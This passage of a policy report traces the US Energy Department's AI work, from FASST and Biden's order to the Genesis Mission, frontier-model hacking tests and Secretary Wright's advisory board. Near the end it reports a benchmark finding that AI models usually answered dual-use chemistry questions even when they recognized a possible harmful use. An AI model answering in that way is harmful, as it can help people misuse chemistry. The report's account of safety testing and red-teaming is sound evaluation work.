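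The department also worked with the Commerce Department, at first on guidance and benchmarks for measuring AI abilities that could cause harm, especially in cybersecurity and biology. On November 20, 2024, the Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute, which tested advanced models, set up a task force on AI risks to national security. The Energy Department and ten of its laboratories joined, along with the Defense and Homeland Security Departments and the National Institutes of Health. This gave the institute access to nuclear expertise it lacked.

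Some of the laboratories' test facilities had a different purpose from the testbeds in Biden's order, which were meant to find out whether a chatbot could help someone attack the grid. Fu described a laboratory facility for testing how well AI tools detect and limit cyberattacks on local power networks. Researchers there connect real control equipment to a simulated grid, so they can attack the system without cutting off anyone's electricity. The laboratories were also working on ways to explain a model's output, for instance by generating a slightly different example and showing how the result would change.

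### Was the department the right place for this work?

Kaushik thought FASST was arguably the Biden administration's most important AI initiative, but he warned that if the department kept all the government's secret security models in one place, an adversary would have "a single point of attack" for extracting the classified data behind them. He considered advanced cybersecurity essential. The 2020 working group had already found the department's cybersecurity for AI badly neglected.

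The department's supporters were cautious about how much authority it should have. Stevens doubted that it should lead on regulation and proposed a supporting role in his 2024 slides. He wrote that regulators would need technical experts independent of the companies, and that the department could be "a trusted neutral party." This role fits the department's nuclear testing well, since no company could supply the same knowledge.

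The department's neutrality is less certain in other areas. The same slides list its strong ties with technology companies as an advantage and criticize the government for having focused on reducing AI's risks rather than exploiting its benefits. The department was also asking Congress for billions of dollars to build its own AI systems. An agency in that position has reasons to play down AI's dangers, even if its scientists are careful.

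In her testimony, Fu presented the Atomic Energy Commission, a predecessor of the Department of Energy, as a model of how a civilian agency can both develop a powerful technology and control its risks. Congress abolished the commission in 1974, largely because critics thought it could not promote nuclear power and regulate it at the same time. The regulators moved to a new, independent agency, and the research eventually moved to the Department of Energy.

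## What became of the proposals after January 2025

President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on January 20, 2025. The Energy Department could still do the work Biden had assigned it, but no presidential order now required it to.

No law protected FASST, because the Senate bill had lapsed earlier that month. Much of its design reappeared in November 2025 in the Genesis Mission, the Trump administration's program to join the laboratories' computers, data and AI into one system for science. According to the Department of Energy, the laboratories have divided their Genesis work among teams for data, infrastructure, models, national challenges and partnerships. All except partnerships closely match the four parts of FASST. Trump did not mention FASST in the founding order, but the similarity suggests the laboratories reused their earlier plan.

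He did not mention the Office of Critical and Emerging Technologies either. Darío Gil, the department's Under Secretary for Science and a former head of research at IBM, is now responsible for coordinating AI for science and directs the new program.

### How the Genesis Mission works

Trump signed the order *Launching the Genesis Mission* (White House, 2025) on November 24, 2025, and compared the mission to the Manhattan Project. He made the Secretary of Energy responsible for carrying it out within the department and gave "general leadership" to his science and technology adviser, who also brings in other agencies. The Department of Energy says the goal is to double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade.

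The main tool is the American Science and Security Platform. Researchers are to train foundation models on federal scientific data, then use AI agents (programs that carry out a series of steps on their own) to test hypotheses and run simulations. Some agents would direct experiments in automated laboratories. The data include federal collections, open scientific datasets, companies' own data and synthetic data from the department's computers.

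Trump gave the Secretary 60 days to list at least 20 national challenges, 90 days to identify available computers and 120 days to choose the first datasets and models. By day 270, August 21, 2026, the Secretary was to try to show a first working version of the platform on at least one challenge.

The platform runs on the American Science Cloud, a network that links computers and data at different sites, according to the National Laboratory of the Rockies' *Genesis Mission*. Experts from all 17 laboratories and the NNSA are building the infrastructure for open, restricted and classified work, according to the Department of Energy's *Infrastructure Team Fact Sheet*. The restricted level accommodates sensitive but unclassified work, which the board had overlooked.

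### Users, partners and money

In December 2025, the department announced its first large investment of over $320 million, partly from that year's tax law, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Advances Investments in AI for Science* (2025). Most of it went to projects at the national laboratories, including $30 million for Argonne, according to Zhang's *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape* (2025).

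In March 2026 the Department of Energy opened a $293 million competition to universities and companies as well as laboratories. The department announced that small teams could win $500,000 to $750,000 for nine months, and large teams $6 million to $15 million over three years. It received more than 5,000 proposals, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia says Genesis Mission has launched hundreds of projects* (2026).

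The Department of Energy announced the first 278 selections on July 22. Universities lead 168 of these projects and the laboratories 87, according to the department's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026). The largest is a $60 million effort to build nuclear plants faster and run them more cheaply. In October the department added 12 large projects worth $159 million and six small ones, for a first-year total of 297, according to its *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). "Super Intelligence" is the administration's current term for AI.

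Winning teams get access to the platform, including AI models from companies and time on the laboratories' computers. The Genesis Mission Consortium, which the research institute RTI International operates for the program, offers another way to get access. Members contribute computing power, expertise or other help and can use shared computers and data through project agreements, according to *The Genesis Mission*, an account by the consultancy Everglade.

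The department lists more than 60 partner organizations, among them Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI, Palantir and xAI. By October, 11 companies had committed $2.4 billion to the consortium, including $1 billion from NVIDIA, $500 million from AMD and $200 million from OpenAI, according to Wilkinson's *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* (2026). The pledges are AI tools and computing credits, so their value depends on the prices the companies charge and on how much researchers use. They also give the companies a chance to win long-term customers at the laboratories.

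More than 15 federal agencies now take part in the Genesis Mission, with roughly $5 billion in research investments and 33 national challenges, according to GovCIO Media's *More Agencies Join Genesis Mission to Further AI-Enabled Research* (2026). The $5 billion covers the whole government, while the failed Senate bill would have funded only the Energy Department's program.

Critics doubt that the program will add to American science if the government cuts research elsewhere. Asad Ramzanali, a White House science official under Biden, argued that Genesis should be part of a larger research portfolio rather than a substitute for other agencies' work, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump's $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds*. In November 2026 Gil rejected reports that his office was diverting research funds to Genesis, according to Zhang's *Genesis Mission Chief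 Takes Stock One Year In* (2026).

### First results

The department demonstrated the platform on July 22, a month before the deadline, but some of the audience were disappointed that the demonstration was a recorded video. It showed a user choosing a company's AI model, generating a key and starting work without waiting for a purchase to go through, according to FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform* (2026). Users from different institutions can also reach the shared resources with a single login, which Gina Tourassi of Oak Ridge said had been both an administrative and a technical challenge. The 2020 working group had found that the department had no system for sharing data and models, a problem the platform addresses.

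The scientific results are harder to judge. Savannah River National Laboratory is using AI to study the gases released when workers turn nuclear waste into glass. Its director, Johney Green, said that a better understanding of these gases could reduce downtime and costs. Researchers at Oak Ridge are using AI and simulations to design fusion power plants. Green and Oak Ridge's director described what they hope to gain but gave no measured improvement.

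Most of the small projects could not have finished by December 2026, because their nine-month terms began in July at the earliest. So far, the program's published achievements are mainly awards, pledges and a platform still under construction. A doubling of scientific productivity will be hard to prove, because counts of papers or patents do not measure their importance. In October the department announced an initiative in metascience, the study of how research works, to advance this goal.

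The EFI Foundation's *AI for DOE, DOE for AI with Adria Wilson* (2026) raises a different objection, that Genesis aims to speed up discovery but "largely stops there." New technologies also need help getting from the laboratory to the market. Wilson, who directs an innovation program at the Clean Economy Project, thinks the department needs to clean up its data before it can make the most of AI.

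### Genesis and the 2024 advice

**A central organization.** Genesis meets several of the board's conditions for success. It has a stated goal, a technically trained leader, substantial resources and the support of the Secretary and the president. It is far larger than the "small team" the board suggested and gives outsiders a bigger role, since universities lead most of the projects and 157 companies take part in the first 278.

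But Genesis is based on an executive order, as Biden's AI policy was, so a later president could revoke it just as quickly. Gil wants Congress to write the program into law and spend more on research, according to Axios' *Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push* (2026).

The board had suggested opening some computers to AI projects in the public interest. Genesis offers outsiders more than computing time, but mainly to those who win an award or sign an agreement. A project would not qualify on public benefit alone. A university team with a model for predicting local rainfall, for example, would have to compete under one of the national challenges or join the consortium.

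The board wanted datasets, algorithms and results to be public. Trump instead called for "secure access to appropriate datasets" and for policies on ownership, licensing and trade secrets. Companies are more likely to share valuable data on these terms, but other scientists may be unable to check the results. Trump also required strict vetting of users and compliance with secrecy, privacy and export rules, safeguards the board had not recommended.

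The department is still pursuing openness. It launched a Genesis Open Models Initiative on August 7, 2026, according to the Department of Energy's *The Genesis Mission* (2025). Because of the initiative, the board's unanswered question about publishing a model's weights now has practical importance.

Genesis departs furthest from the board's advice on public-interest limits. The board wanted the department to weigh each project's risks to society and national security, and to refuse or limit the project if necessary. Trump kept the concern for security, but his only general instruction about the public interest is that outside partnerships should "maximize public benefit." He did not define the phrase or name anyone to judge whether partnerships meet that standard. The Secretary must report each year on the platform, its users, scientific results and partnerships, but the reports need not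 cover harm or projects the department turned down.

The department's actions since January 2025 match only part of the advice in the board's two companion reports. The department has released PermitAI, a tool to speed up environmental permitting, which was one of the main subjects of the December 2024 report. It has also chosen federal sites where private developers can build AI data centers and power plants. These sites could serve some of the purposes of the board's proposed data center testbed, but only if the developers let researchers experiment with the equipment and publish what they measure. The four new testbeds that the department announced in October 2026, with $30 million over three years, are for robotics and automated science, according to the Department of Energy's *The Energy Department is Ushering in a Golden Age of American Science* (2026).

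### Safety research and the testing of frontier models

The Department of Energy says it still tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Its web page *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which it updated in May 2026, describes adversarial testing, or red-teaming, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats and for cyberattacks on the power grid. The department is also building AI testbeds, assessing models' scientific abilities and developing ways to train AI without exposing private data.

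This work is close to what President Biden ordered in 2023 and goes well beyond the board's advice. But the department gives no test results on its page and doesn't name the laboratories or models involved. The page dates from Jennifer Granholm's tenure as energy secretary, so some of the work it covers may be old.

Genesis includes some related research. One of the consortium's four working groups covers developing models and validating them, which means checking whether their answers are right. Validation would not screen out dangerous models, however, because accurate answers can also serve harmful purposes. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that has joined Genesis, is working with the nonprofit MITRE to evaluate AI agents that could help defend power grids and water systems.

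Trump's main order on testing the most advanced AI models gives the Energy Department a peripheral role. Executive Order 14409 of June 2, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), directs the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to set up a classified process for measuring AI models' hacking abilities. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models." Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order rules out using these provisions to create a licensing requirement.

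The Secretary of Energy is not among the officials Trump named, though the agencies in charge may coordinate with others "as appropriate." The department's expertise in nuclear weapons is of little use for this process, which measures only hacking. The department's facilities for staging cyberattacks on a simulated grid would be more relevant.

Three days later, in a national security memorandum, Trump gave the department a more definite role. He told the Secretaries of Energy and Defense, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA director to work with industry on securing data centers and advanced AI, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The work could include joint testing and research. The service sees an apparent shift in federal policy from AI safety, such as making systems act in line with human values, to AI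 security, such as protecting them from attackers.

A White House official said officials had finished the voluntary framework by its August deadline, according to Stanciuc's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (2026). CBS News reported in September that the government had not published it. Without the text, outsiders can't tell whether the department or its laboratories have any role in the tests.

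The Commerce Department's testing center, which worked with ten of the laboratories in 2024 as the AI Safety Institute, is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In October 2026 Scale AI published DualChem, a test it had developed with the center, according to Alder's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). The test has 600 questions about chemistry that could be used for good or harm, including molecular design. Scale tested about 30 advanced models, which were generally about 50% accurate, and the best reached roughly 67%. The models usually answered even when they recognized that a question might have a harmful use.

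The result matters for Genesis, which lets researchers use AI models from private companies for the same kind of chemistry. Refusing every ambiguous question would block much legitimate research, so the department needs other safeguards, such as vetting users and watching for suspicious series of requests.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes outside checks on the new testing process. Its author, Mingyan (Iris) Liu, objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. She wants the Defense Department to appoint federally funded research centers as independent assessors, while the government keeps the final decision. These centers already have secure facilities and technical staff and don't depend on money from AI developers.

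None of the four centers she names is an Energy Department laboratory, although nearly all of the department's laboratories have the same legal form. The department's laboratories would bring useful knowledge of the grid and of weapons. Their independence is more open to question, because the companies whose models they would assess include OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which are contributing to Genesis.

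### Secretary Wright's board

On July 9, 2026, nearly 18 months after Granholm left office, Energy Secretary Chris Wright announced 20 new members of the Secretary of Energy Advisory Board. Their terms run until May 2028, according to the Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces Newly Appointed Members* (2026). The department later renewed the board for two years from August 26, according to PRIA's *Energy Secretary's Board Gets Two More Years* (2026).

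At least six members come from oil and gas, according to Acharya's *DOE unveils new members of Chris Wright’s advisory board* (2026). Others run power companies or invest in energy. Two work directly on AI infrastructure: Vladimir Troy, a vice president of NVIDIA, and Tag Greason, co-chief executive of QTS Data Centers. Lucian Niemeyer heads the organization Building Cyber Security. Steve Koonin of Stanford's Hoover Institution is the only member listed with a university post.

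This board is well placed to advise on powering data centers, but no one on it is listed as a specialist in AI safety. In 2023, NVIDIA's chief scientist spoke to Granholm's board as a guest. Now an NVIDIA employee, Troy, is a member of the board, and the company is the largest contributor to the Genesis consortium. Troy's advice on AI computing could be well informed and still favor his employer.

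The board is supposed to meet quarterly. In his announcement, Wright gave no date for a first meeting and assigned no study of AI. If the members take up AI, they will advise on a program whose structure was settled before their appointment, as Granholm's board did in 2024.
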